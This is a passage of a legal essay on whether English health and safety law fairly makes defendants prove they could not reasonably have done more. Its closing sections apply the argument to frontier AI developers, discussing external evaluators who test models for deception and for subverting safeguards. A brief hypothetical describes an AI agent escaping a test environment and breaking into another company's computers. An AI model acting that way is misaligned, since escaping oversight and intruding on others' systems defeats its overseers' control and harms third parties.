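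The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Notes* (2008) trace the plan to raise penalties to a review that government departments and HSE carried out in 1999, three years before the Court of Appeal relied in *Davies* on the fact that the defendant could not be imprisoned. A backbench MP, Keith Hill, eventually took the Bill to raise them through the Commons with government support. According to the department's *Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008* (2014), a memorandum to a parliamentary committee on how the Act had worked, one of the main arguments for it was that judges wanted to be able to jail rogue gas fitters who had put the public at serious risk.

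Supporters therefore had flagrant offenders in mind. A jury is unlikely to doubt that an unqualified fitter could reasonably have done more, so section 40 would rarely affect the verdict in such a case. But the new maximum applies to every individual convicted under the general duties, including someone convicted because the jury could not decide whether he had done enough.

### One sentence from Lord Hope

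The 2008 Act received Royal Assent on 16 October 2008 and came into force on 16 January 2009, for offences committed on or after that date. The House of Lords decided *Chargot* on 10 December 2008 (as CMS records), when Parliament had enacted the new penalties but no court could yet impose them. They could never have applied to George Ruttle, the director in the case, because the fatal accident happened in January 2003.

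In paragraph 30 of the judgment, Lord Hope approved the result in *Davies* and most of its reasoning. He noted that the penalties for individuals had gone up but, given the purpose of the legislation, he did not think that this change "renders what was previously proportionate disproportionate".

The only reason in that sentence is the Act's purpose, which is to protect people from being hurt. In *Davies*, the court had already counted that purpose in favour of section 40, alongside the absence of prison. The purpose was the same in 2008 as in 2002, so it is hard to see how it could make up for the loss of the other reason. Two paragraphs earlier, in a passage that *Don't mention rights* reproduces, Lord Hope had cited Lord Bingham's view that no "rule of thumb" can settle whether a reverse burden is justified. A court has to examine all the facts and circumstances of the particular provision,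 which plainly include the penalty.

Lord Hope's conclusion is easier to defend than his explanation. A court can lose one of five reasons for a reverse burden and still find it proportionate. He had also just compared employers with the traders in *Johnstone*, who faced up to ten years in prison. If the burden on those traders was acceptable, a two-year maximum was unlikely to make section 40 disproportionate. He didn't make this argument in that passage, where he compared only what employers and traders can be expected to know and do.

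Section 40's compatibility with the presumption of innocence was also peripheral to the case. According to Casemine, the three questions the Court of Appeal sent to the Lords were all about how specifically the prosecution must identify what the defendants did wrong. The defendants did, however, use Article 6(2) to argue that the prosecution should have to prove more.

### The care-home case

*AH Ltd*, the case about the scalding bath in a nursing home, gave the courts a better opportunity to consider prison because the resident died in 2015, when the new penalties applied. Prosecutors charged the company and one of its directors, whom the Court of Appeal called Mr SJ. They blamed the unsuitable valve and inadequate training and oversight of the staff. Both defendants pleaded not guilty.

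Before the trial, the two sides asked Mrs Justice Thornton to rule on who had to prove what was reasonably practicable. She ruled for the prosecution on 5 February 2021, and the defendants sought permission to appeal.

The company gave four reasons for reconsidering *Davies*. First, it said that reasonable practicability is part of the offence. Parliament could have imposed an absolute duty and added a defence, as it had for mine owners in 1911, but it chose not to. The company relied on *Lee Kwong-kut*, where the Privy Council had refused to treat the third element of a Hong Kong offence as a "special defence" and had held that making the defendant disprove it violated the presumption of innocence. Second, the company complained that *Davies* had treated the same words first as part of the offence and then as a defence.

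The company also challenged the distinction between regulatory offences and "truly criminal" ones, which the court in *Davies* had used as a reason not to follow *Lambert*. It cited a 2010 consultation paper in which the Law Commission, the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, had called the distinction "familiar but misleading".

The company's last argument was that prosecutors no longer need the reverse burden. HSE has wide powers to investigate, and the company pointed to the volume of material the prosecution had gathered in this case. Since 1994, juries have also been able to hold a defendant's silence against him in some circumstances, which they could not do when Parliament passed the 1974 Act. If an employer knows what precautions it took and refuses to explain them, the jury may therefore count that against it, whoever carries the burden. The company compared this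 with *Webster*, where the Court of Appeal had read down an old corruption law partly because such inferences had become available. The comparison has some force against section 40 itself, but it is a weaker reason for departing from *Davies*, which the court decided eight years after the 1994 change.

Mr SJ adopted these arguments and added one that was stronger for him than for his company. The court in *Davies* had relied on the absence of a prison sentence, but Mr SJ could now be imprisoned for up to two years.

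The Court of Appeal refused permission on 16 March 2021. Green counts just three paragraphs of the judgment on the central issue. Lord Justice Bean accepted that Lord Hope's approval of *Davies* might be obiter "in the limited sense" that the Lords had been asked a slightly different question, but he considered it binding. He said that Parliament had already introduced the two-year maximum prison sentence by the time of *Chargot*, and that this had not deterred the Lords from approving *Davies*. He concluded that it was "simply not open" to a trial judge or the Court of Appeal to hold that *Davies* was wrong.

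That is an orthodox ruling about precedent, and it settles how judges must direct juries. The court added that it would have found it very hard to depart from *Davies* even without *Chargot*. *AH Ltd* is therefore strong authority for the rule, but it adds almost nothing to the argument for it. The court dealt with proportionality in one sentence, saying that there is "nothing disproportionate" in section 40. It did not compare the two-year maximum with the sentences in other cases, ask whether the four remaining reasons in *Davies* were enough, or mention that the new penalties were not yet in force when Lord Hope wrote.

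### Directors and section 37

The company, rather than Mr SJ personally, owed the general duties, and prosecutors charged him under section 37, which makes a director or similar officer guilty of the company's offence if he consented to or connived at it, or if it was attributable to his neglect. Verrico and Steele, in *Most recent HSE statistics show limited action against management*, explain that neglect can include failing to act on information the director should have known about. In *Chargot*, according to Casemine, the Lords thought the jury was entitled to infer at least neglect from Mr Ruttle's own statement about his direct involvement in the work.

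The prosecution has to make the jury sure of the consent, connivance or neglect. It must also establish that the company committed an offence, and can rely on section 40 to do so. Three individuals who face the same maximum sentence can therefore be tried under different rules on the burden of proof.

| Defendant | What the prosecution must prove | What the defence must prove | Maximum sentence |
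|---|---|---|---|
| Individual who employs people (sections 2 and 3) | The duty, and that somebody was exposed to a risk | That he could not reasonably have done more | 2 years |
| Director (section 37) | The same facts about the company, and the director's consent, connivance or neglect | That the company could not reasonably have done more | 2 years |
| Employee (section 7) | That he failed to take reasonable care | Nothing | 2 years |

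How much the extra requirement protects a director depends on what he did. Suppose he never read a report warning about the valves in his care home. The jury is sure he should have read it, but cannot decide whether replacing all the valves was worth the cost. Under section 40, the company is guilty. The director can still argue that its offence was not attributable to his neglect, because a sensible person who read the report might still have left the valves alone. A jury that took this argument seriously ought to acquit him.

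Suppose instead that the director did read the report, thought hard about it and decided that new valves would cost too much. He knew about the danger and agreed to leave it, so the prosecution may have little trouble proving consent. He then avoids conviction only if the defence proves that his decision was reasonable. Section 37 may therefore give less protection to a director who considered a risk than to one who overlooked it, at least where the jury is undecided about the precaution.

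A sole trader has no such extra requirement to rely on. Davies was prosecuted personally under section 3, and if the same accident happened today he could go to prison after a trial in which the prosecution proved only that he had exposed the subcontractor to a risk. The reasoning in *Davies* is therefore hardest to defend for people in his position.

### How often do courts imprison people?

Courts used their new powers, according to HSE figures in the Department for Work and Pensions' 2014 memorandum. From April 2006 to mid-January 2009, before the change, 78 of 3,338 offences (2%) led to a prison sentence, a suspended sentence or a community order. From then until March 2013, 221 of 3,042 (7%) did. In the higher courts the share rose from 4% to 18%, partly because many less serious cases had moved to the lower courts. The figures cover all health and safety offences, including breaches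 of gas regulations and of inspectors' notices, to which the reverse burden often does not apply.

In 2019/20, according to Green, about 8% of convictions led to immediate custody, and 31% led to an immediate, suspended or community sentence. Green gives these figures when discussing individuals but describes them as shares of all convictions, so it is unclear whether they include companies, which cannot be imprisoned. For 2020/21, the law firm Weightmans reports immediate custody in 2% of cases, suspended sentences in 10% and community sentences in 8%. The custodial sentences were most often for gas safety breaches. The fall from 8% to 2% may be weak evidence of a change in judges' attitudes, because the two sources may not be counting the same thing and the pandemic disrupted the courts. The headline enforcement figures in HSE's *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024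 to 2025* cover prosecutions, fines and notices, but not prison sentences.

Directors form a small part of these totals. Cedrec's *More prosecutions for senior managers* (2012) reports that 43 directors and senior managers faced section 37 charges in 2010/11, compared with a low of 10 in previous years. By 2018/19 the number of cases had fallen to 29, according to Verrico and Steele. Of the 23 people convicted that year, nine received custodial sentences, ranging from a suspended sentence to ten months. Verrico and Steele found no manager or director of a large company among those convicted.

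The conviction rate in those 29 cases was 79%, against 93% for HSE prosecutions generally. The lower rate is consistent with consent, connivance or neglect being hard to prove, but four more convictions would have closed the gap.

More recent cases follow a similar pattern. Kingsley Napley's round-up for 2025 includes the director of a cladding company whose worker fell through a fragile roof. The company had planned the job from photographs without visiting the site, and the cherry picker it hired could not reach the whole roof. The director pleaded guilty under section 37 and received a suspended four-month prison sentence with 200 hours of unpaid work.

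Sentencing also reduces the risk that someone will go to prison because a jury was undecided. A judge normally has to be sure of any disputed fact that makes an offence more serious, so a defendant convicted only because of the burden of proof should have a strong argument for a fine rather than prison. But that depends on the judge working out why the jury convicted, and juries do not give reasons. The defendant would still have a criminal record, and four of the directors convicted in 2018/19 were banned from running companies for between three and seven years.

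### Two years, ten years and life

Courts deciding whether a reverse burden is fair look at the maximum penalty more than the usual one. By that measure, section 40 is well within the range judges have accepted. The Lords read down the burden on Lambert, who faced life imprisonment, but would have placed a legal burden on Johnstone, who faced ten years. The closest match is the offence of carrying a knife in public, which had a two-year maximum when the courts upheld a legal burden in *Lynch* and *Matthews*.

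The knife cases make it difficult to argue that two years is by itself too long, but they help the prosecution less on the other factors. Matthews had to prove only his own reason for carrying a knife, whereas an employer can be honestly mistaken about what was reasonably practicable. *Johnstone* also requires a more compelling reason for a reverse burden as the punishment increases. Moving from a fine to two years in prison must raise that requirement, but the courts in *Chargot* and *AH Ltd* did not consider by how much.

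Parliament's decision to raise the penalty can be used to argue for or against the reverse burden. It suggests that Parliament had come to see these offences as more serious, but it also means that a wrongly convicted defendant has more to lose. Lord Nicholls described this paradox in *Johnstone*.

### What would a further challenge need?

Neither the Supreme Court nor the European Court of Human Rights appears to have ruled on section 40 since the new penalties came into force. *AH Ltd* was poorly suited to a Supreme Court appeal because the Court generally cannot hear a case in which the Court of Appeal has refused permission to appeal. To reach the Supreme Court, a new defendant would have to get the Court of Appeal's permission, lose the appeal, and persuade the judges that the case raised a point of law of general public importance.

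The Supreme Court could then treat Lord Hope's remark about prison as obiter, since nobody in *Chargot* could have been imprisoned. It could also depart from *Chargot* openly, as it may with House of Lords decisions, though it rarely does. Even then, the defendant would have to persuade the court under *Sheldrake* that a legal burden is no longer a justified limit on the presumption of innocence, now that offenders can be imprisoned and *Chargot* has reduced what the prosecution must prove after an injury. His best evidence would be that HSE could still enforce the Act if employers carried only an evidential burden. *Webster* would also help him, because the court in that case accepted that changed circumstances can make an old burden disproportionate.

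A challenge to section 40 would depend heavily on who the defendant was. A company cannot be imprisoned, so it could not object to prison on its own behalf. The strongest challenge would come from a sole trader who was jailed after an unusual accident and whose trial had depended on whether one more precaution was worth its cost.

If he won, the court would have to decide how far its ruling went. It might read section 40 down for individuals and leave the legal burden on companies. A jury trying a company and its director together could then convict the company because it had not proved that it did enough, and acquit the director because the prosecution had not made them sure that the company did too little. That would be awkward, but juries already apply different rules when an employer and an employee stand trial together. A court might still be reluctant to give the word "prove" two meanings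 in the same section.

The defendant would have to exhaust his appeals in the UK before taking his case to Strasbourg. There he would have to show that section 40, as the courts had applied it to him, exceeded the "reasonable limits" that *Salabiaku* allows, given what was at stake for him. The possibility of prison would help him, because it makes it harder for the government to argue, relying on *Jussila*, that the offence lies outside "the hard core of criminal law". But the *Salabiaku* test gives states considerable latitude. The government could reply that he was free to call any evidence, that he had to meet only the civil standard, and that Parliament could lawfully have made him liable with no defence.

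## Does choosing a hazardous business justify carrying the burden?

It is fair to ask someone who chooses to run a dangerous business how he kept it safe. Lawyers call this argument the licensing rationale, and the Court of Appeal relied on it in *Davies*. It is a good reason to impose strict duties on employers and expect them to explain themselves, but a weaker reason to convict an employer whose explanation leaves the jury undecided, especially if he could go to prison.

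### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The activity is optional, and people usually take it up for profit.
2. Anyone who takes it up can find out beforehand what controls the law imposes.
3. That person is in charge of the risks the activity creates.
4. It is therefore fair to make him account for those risks in court.

The word "licensing" is mostly a metaphor. A motorist needs a licence, but the general duties in the 1974 Act apply to every employer, including those who never needed permission to trade. On this argument, choosing to employ people is like applying for a licence with conditions attached.

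Part of this reasoning was familiar in England before the Act. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), in a passage that Glover quotes, Lord Diplock said that where "citizens have a choice whether they participate or not" in a dangerous activity, a court might infer that Parliament meant to place a higher duty of care on those who do. Even if they must take more care, it does not follow that they must also prove they took it.

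### Wholesale Travel

The Supreme Court of Canada narrowly took that further step in *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group Inc. and Chedore* (1991). Prosecutors had charged a travel company with five counts of false or misleading advertising. The company had a defence if it established that the falsehood was an error and that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent it. The maximum penalty was five years in prison. A company cannot go to prison, but the court let this one rely on the rights of individuals because the same provisions applied to both.

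Justice Cory gave two reasons for treating regulatory offences differently from other crimes. The first was the need to protect vulnerable people, such as employees and consumers. The second was what he called the licensing justification. In an ordinary criminal trial, the question is whether the defendant chose to do what the prosecution alleges. The licensing justification relies on an earlier choice, to enter a regulated field, by which the defendant "accepted certain terms and conditions of entry". Cory also thought regulated defendants were in the best position to control any harm.

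Cory concluded that making defendants prove due diligence did not violate the presumption of innocence. The licensing justification was not his only reason. *Is Presuming Guilt for Regulatory Offences still Constitutional but Wrong?*, a study of the case twenty years later by the Ontario judge Libman, cites the scholar Marie Comiskey's view that Cory was driven mainly by a worry about enforcement. He feared that regulators would hardly ever win a conviction if they had to disprove due diligence beyond reasonable doubt.

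Only one other judge agreed with Cory that the burden left the presumption of innocence intact. Justice Iacobucci and two others thought the burden violated the presumption but was a justified limit, partly because people who choose a regulated activity must accept responsibility for harm caused by their lack of diligence. Chief Justice Lamer and three others would have struck the burden down. It therefore survived by five votes to four, although seven of the nine judges thought it infringed the presumption.

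Even the leading dissent, by Lamer, left room for a reverse burden backed only by fines. His main objection was to the prison sentence. He wrote that "jail is jail, whatever the reason for it", and he did not accept that the state needed to convict careful people in order to catch careless ones. Parliament could instead presume negligence from a false advertisement and let the defendant rebut the presumption with something less than proof on the balance of probabilities. Or it could keep the full burden on the defendant and remove the prison sentence, which he thought would intrude far less on constitutional rights.

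According to testimony on openparliament.ca, the court then "very summarily" applied the same conclusion to workplace safety charges against the builder Ellis-Don and one of its employees.

Canada's Parliament abandoned the advertising offence in 1999. Regulators can now use a civil procedure instead, and for a criminal conviction the prosecution must prove that the defendant knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement. Libman treats this as evidence that regulators can manage without the reverse burden. The licensing rationale can still hold, because a burden can be fair without being necessary, but a court applying Article 6(2) must also consider necessity.

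### Is there a separate class of regulatory offences?

Justice Cory used the defendant's choice to explain why the law may treat regulatory offences differently. Glover goes further and uses it to define them. He would call an offence regulatory if it is connected with a lawful activity that the defendant voluntarily engages in and that seriously endangers public health or safety. Courts would then normally presume that a legal burden is justified. His main example is being drunk in charge of a car, the offence in *Sheldrake*, because drivers hold an actual licence. In 1910 a judge asked whether the butcher or the public should take the risk of unsound meat, and Glover asks the same question about the drunk person beside his car.

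Glover had good reason to want a new definition. Under the usual one, an offence is "truly criminal" if people regard a conviction as disgraceful. But people do blame companies that pollute rivers and butchers who sell bad meat, and lawyers have traditionally classed both offences as regulatory. Glover's own test, however, would probably exclude the offence in *Wholesale Travel*, the case from which he took the argument, because a travel company's misleading advertisements rarely endanger anybody's health. The presumption is also hard to reconcile with Lord Bingham's view in *Sheldrake* that no rule of thumb can settle whether a burden is justified.

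The Law Commission's *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts* (2010), the consultation paper that the nursing-home company cited in *AH Ltd*, abandoned the distinction. The Commission noted that regulators often depend on offences nobody would call technical, such as dishonestly giving false information to get a licence. It also listed decisions that seem to follow no principle. Courts had held that using a radio station without a licence was truly criminal. They had held the same about departing from an approved building plan, though a builder would commit that offence even if the change made the building much safer. Yet selling a lottery ticket to a child under 16, which carried up to two years in prison, was held not to be truly criminal. The Commission suspected that the judges were really worried about whether prosecutors were acting fairly.

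This is a serious problem for *Davies*, which relied on the distinction, but the licensing rationale can be defended without the label. A court can ask directly whether the defendant chose the activity, could learn its rules and was in charge of the risk. The Law Commission drew a similar line when it decided which offences to study. It included those that regulate chemists, who belong to a licensed trade before they do anything wrong, but left out drug dealing, because in law most dealers identify themselves as dealers only by committing the offence. The Commission was not opposed to every reverse burden, since its terms of reference included a possible due diligence defence for the accused to prove.

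But the Law Commission also provisionally proposed that the criminal law should deal only with seriously reprehensible conduct, and that civil penalties should replace low-level offences wherever they would work about as well. The Commission says the government has adopted some of its regulatory proposals in guidance to departments. If Parliament followed this policy fully, the offences left in the criminal courts would all carry real stigma. It would then be much harder to argue that a wrongful conviction matters less because the offence is only regulatory.

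### How free is the choice?

A large company plainly chooses its business, but a sole trader may have much less choice. A roofer who has done nothing else for thirty years may have to choose between roofing and unemployment. He can still decide which jobs to accept and how to do them, so the argument from choice partly holds, but his choice of trade is weaker evidence of what he has agreed to.

Employees have even less choice. English law takes some account of this by leaving the burden on the prosecution when an employee is tried under section 7. According to the Canadian testimony, the court in *Ellis-Don* did not treat employees differently.

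Libman describes the legal scholar Kent Roach's criticism of an Ontario law-reform report. Roach thought the reformers worried too much about "individuals outmatched by the state". Organisations commit many pollution and safety offences, and Roach wanted the reformers to ask whether a company should have the benefit of any reasonable doubt before a court fines it for a hazardous activity. This is a good reply to the point about small traders, but it supports only a narrower rule than section 40, which applies equally to a multinational and a roofer.

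The hazard matters more to this justification than the profit motive. The Court of Appeal summarised *Davies* as saying that duty-holders act "probably for gain", but section 40 applies equally to an NHS trust. Justice Cory accepted that the licensing argument would not apply to conduct "so mundane and apparently harmless" that nobody would expect the law to regulate it. The 1974 Act makes no such exception, so a firm of bookkeepers carries the same burden as a chemical works, even though the rationale suits the chemical works better.

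### What does an entrant accept?

Someone who freely enters a dangerous trade has not obviously agreed that an undecided jury may convict him. Suppose a statute let inspectors visit restaurant kitchens without warning and let juries settle close cases against the owners by tossing a coin. Opening a restaurant might count as accepting the inspections, but nobody would think it made the coin-tossing fair. The owner knew about both rules in advance, so knowing about a rule is not enough to show that the state was entitled to make it.

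Defenders of the burden can reply that they do not need the entrant's agreement. When a jury cannot decide, one side has to lose, and it may as well be the person who created the risk and hoped to profit from it. Glover argues that a drunk driver looks innocent only if we ignore his earlier decision to take up a dangerous activity. This argument works well in a claim for compensation, where a mistake in either direction costs one side money. But a criminal conviction also condemns the defendant, and an employer who took every reasonable precaution has done nothing that the Act forbids, including in his earlier decision to go into business, which was lawful.

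A better reply is that someone who knows about the burden before entering the business has time to keep records, as the circus in *Fantasia* could have done. This makes the burden less harsh only if the defendant can obtain the evidence he needs.

The last step of the argument also has a gap, because making someone "account for" a risk could mean giving him either an evidential burden or a legal one. The licensing rationale easily supports an evidential burden, but the defendant's decision to enter the business does not explain why he should carry a legal burden.

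Two Canadian lawyers, Clayton Ruby and Kenneth Jull, suggested a compromise that fits the rationale better than section 40 does. The prosecution would announce in advance whether it was seeking a prison sentence. An individual facing prison would carry no more than an evidential burden, while a company, or an individual not facing prison, would have to prove due diligence. Libman would go further and make the prosecution prove a guilty mind whenever it sought prison. A business can plausibly treat the risk of an undeserved fine as a cost of a dangerous trade, but it is much less plausible that anyone accepts the risk of an undeserved prison sentence on the same terms.

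### Frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, satisfy the first premise better than Davies did. They choose to train these models, and they could do other work. Training takes a great deal of money, which investors mostly provide in the hope of profit. Leading developers have also warned publicly that their models could do serious harm, so they could hardly rely on Justice Cory's exception for activities that seem harmless.

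Developers also have a good deal of control. They choose the training data, the tests, the safeguards and the release date. If they run the model on their own computers, they can monitor how people use it after release, and can restrict or withdraw it.

Some developers instead release their models openly, so anyone can download and alter a copy. The original developer controls the decision to release the model but cannot change or withdraw the copies afterwards. A company that adapts a downloaded model controls its own changes but may know little about how the model was trained. A company that only hosts the model for customers controls even less. The same company can play more than one of these roles, so a court would have to look at the particular risk.

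| Who | What they control | Would the rationale fit, given a suitable statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that runs its own model | Training, testing, release and later access | Yes |
| Developer that releases its model openly | Training, testing and the decision to release | Yes, for its decisions up to release |
| Company that adapts an open model | Its own changes and the service it offers | Only for those changes and that service |
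| Company that hosts an open model for others | Access to its computers | Weakly |
| Employee of any of these | His own work | No |

The second premise fails because in most places no statute yet sets the controls that a frontier developer could be taken to have accepted. The developer's voluntary promises are a poor substitute, because it can usually rewrite them. The Law Commission describes a regulatory context as one where a government department or agency has the legal task of developing and enforcing standards in a specialised area. Without such a body, a developer that enters the business has not entered a regulated field.

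To rely on the licensing rationale, a legislature would therefore have to define which developers it meant, impose a safety duty on them and have a regulator set and enforce standards. It would also have to say expressly that developers carry the burden of proof, so that they knew the terms before they acted. Many developers are already in business, but so were most employers in 1974, and they could decide whether to carry on under the new Act. A developer cannot make that choice about a model it has already released openly, because it cannot recall the copies. The duty could fairly cover the developer's next release and any model it still runs itself.

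## Does the defendant's better knowledge justify the burden?

An employer usually knows more about its own precautions than a prosecutor does. That is a good reason to make the employer explain them, but a weaker reason to make it prove that it could not reasonably have done more, because it may not know that either. Frontier developers are an extreme case, because they hold most of the records of how they trained and tested their models but often cannot predict what a model would have done under a different safeguard.

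Lawyers who say that the defendant knows best may mean any of three things. Suppose toxic gas escapes from a chemical works:

1. The company knows what it did, such as which valves it fitted and when somebody last inspected them.
2. The company can find out more cheaply what else it could have done, for example by trying a different valve on its own plant.
3. Only the company has the expertise to judge whether a different valve would have prevented the escape.

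In *Davies*, the Court of Appeal relied on the defendant's knowledge of his own precautions and, in complicated cases, on his expertise. The majority in *Nimmo* focused more on how easily each side could prove the point. An employer knows what it did, but most contested trials are about whether it could have done more.

### From pheasants to licences

Lawyers trace the argument to Mr Justice Bayley's judgment in *R v Turner* (1816). Magistrates had convicted Turner of possessing pheasants and hares without being qualified. The game laws recognised about ten qualifications, as the Court of Appeal noted in *R v Edwards*, the case about the unlicensed bar in Brixton. A prosecutor would have had to disprove all of them, whereas Turner needed to prove only one. Bayley held that when one side asserts a negative and the truth is peculiarly within the other side's knowledge, the side that knows must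 prove the affirmative.

Courts later used the same reasoning for licences. According to the case summary *Rex v Oliver*, a court held in 1944 that a defendant must prove he has a licence because this is "a fact peculiarly within his own knowledge". That description fits a licence poorly, because the authority that issued it also knows about it.

The judges in *R v Edwards* could find no guidance on how a court should decide who knew what. According to the case summary *Regina v Edwards*, they avoided the problem by holding that the rule did not depend on the defendant having peculiar knowledge.

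In *Hunt*, Lord Griffiths gave a better explanation of the old cases. He said, in a passage reproduced by Estates Gazette, that the courts had put the burden on defendants where it "can be easily discharged". An old Missouri case, *State v. Hirsch* (on vLex), similarly distinguished a ferry or bar licence, which the defendant can easily produce, from facts that need outside evidence. Section 40 imposes the harder kind of burden, because no authority certifies that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

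### Knowing something and proving it

A defendant may know a fact but be unable to prove it. If Davies had checked that his yard was clear before he called for the digger, he would know that he had, but perhaps only the subcontractor who died could have confirmed it. A large company is more likely to have records, but it knows only what its staff know. The engineer who rejected a different valve may have left years before the trial, or may now want to blame the managers.

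The usual reply is that a business can create the evidence it needs in advance. The burden also discourages employers from remaining ignorant of dangers. If the prosecution carries the legal burden, an employer that never measures a danger leaves less evidence for a prosecutor to find. Under section 40, the lack of measurements makes it harder for the employer to prove its defence.

That incentive matters in hazardous industries. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. But this happened while formal compliance procedures were in place, so an employer that fears the burden of proof may produce more paperwork without examining the danger more closely.

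Another objection is that if better knowledge were enough to reverse the burden, defendants would have to disprove intent in every crime that requires it. A burglar, for example, knows better than anyone else whether he meant to steal when he climbed through the window. The Privy Council rejected a similar argument in *Attygalle v R* (1936), an appeal from Ceylon. The trial judge had told the jury that the two accused had to prove they had not performed a criminal operation on a woman, because only they knew what had happened while she was unconscious under chloroform.

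Defenders of section 40 can answer that they do not rely on the defendant's better knowledge alone. It was one of five reasons the court gave in *Davies*. In *Sheldrake*, the motorist's knowledge of his own plans counted against him only after the prosecution had shown that he was drunk and in charge of a car. This answers the burglar example, but it means that better knowledge can show only that a burden is not too harsh. Defenders still need another reason why the defendant should carry it.

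The prosecution can obtain much of what the employer knows. Section 20 of the 1974 Act lets inspectors enter premises, take samples, demand documents and require people to answer questions. In the Crown Court, the defence must also outline its case in writing before the trial.

These powers work best for finding out what the employer did, since a maintenance log is as useful to an inspector as to the company that kept it. They help somewhat in establishing what else the employer could have done, because HSE can ask a supplier what another valve would have cost. They do little to make up for a lack of expertise, since an inspector with ten thousand pages about an unfamiliar chemical process may not know which page matters. Prosecutors also cannot use a compelled answer against the person who gave it, which limits the power's use against a sole trader who kept no records.

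An evidential burden would also push the employer to share what it knows. A legal burden adds to this only when the jury has heard that evidence and still cannot decide, and it is then less clear why the employer's better knowledge should justify a conviction.

The best answer is that the employer could have removed the doubt before the accident by testing the alternative. This is persuasive if a test would have settled the matter, but much less so if nobody knew how to run one.

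### What frontier developers let outsiders see

The knowledge gap is unusually wide in frontier AI. Developers hold training records, internal test results and incident logs. Kierans and colleagues argue that, because of this secrecy, it is largely the companies, or evaluators under contract to them, who must verify that powerful models are safe. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, adds that the companies also have much of the relevant technical expertise. All three kinds of superior knowledge therefore seem, at first sight, to favour a reverse burden.

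In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself.

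According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require them to redact sensitive information within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls within them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a developer's power to redact evidence matters. The evaluators studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the existence of the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

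A House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, named four assessors. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

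| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |
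| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | It sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. But it can report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

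Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that some assessors can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

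Much of this knowledge gap exists because developers choose what to share. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also depends on their cooperation. A legislature could give a regulator investigative powers like those in section 20, which are much harder to refuse than a request for information. The regulator could then learn a great deal about what a developer had done without a reverse burden, though it would still need staff who could understand what they found.

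### What developers do not know

Developers are often unsure what their own evidence means, so complete access to it would not settle every question. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

According to White's summary of the result, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, but with substantial uncertainty. To know AI's exact share, Anthropic would have to know how fast it would have moved without AI. A developer on trial under a rule like section 40 would face the same kind of question about what would have happened if it had acted differently, and having all the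 records would not be enough to answer it.

A developer can also be right about safety but unable to prove it. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy to measure the model's capabilities, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, so Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. A developer in this position could lose in court if it bore the legal burden of proof, even though it was right.

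Experts with access to private information can also disagree about whether a developer has crossed a limit it set itself. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the company's August report, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

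OpenAI has asked METR to look for failures that its existing tests and monitors may have missed, and OpenAI can hardly give evidence about failures it has not found. Customers may also know things the developer does not. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out in remarks reported by EconoTimes that the software around a model can change what the model can do. If a customer wrote that software, the developer may never have seen it.

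How much a developer's knowledge helps it at trial would therefore depend on the precaution in dispute. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment and breaks into another company's computers. The prosecution says a second monitoring system would have caught it. The developer can prove which monitors it ran and what they flagged. If it saved a record of the agent's activity, it can also run that record through the proposed monitor to see whether the monitor raises an alarm. Davies could not replay his accident, so a developer may be better able than he was to prove that an extra precaution would not have helped.

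Suppose the prosecution says that different training would have stopped the agent from trying to escape. To test this, the developer might have to train a new model at great expense, and the new model's behaviour might still not show what the original would have done. If the developer carries the legal burden, it could be convicted because nobody knows whether different training would have worked.

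One response is that a company should not run a system if it can't tell whether its safeguards work. That may well be right, but it is an argument for caution and does not depend on the developer knowing more than the prosecutor. A legislature that accepts it could make it an offence to run an inadequately tested system, and the prosecution could prove that offence from the developer's own test records.

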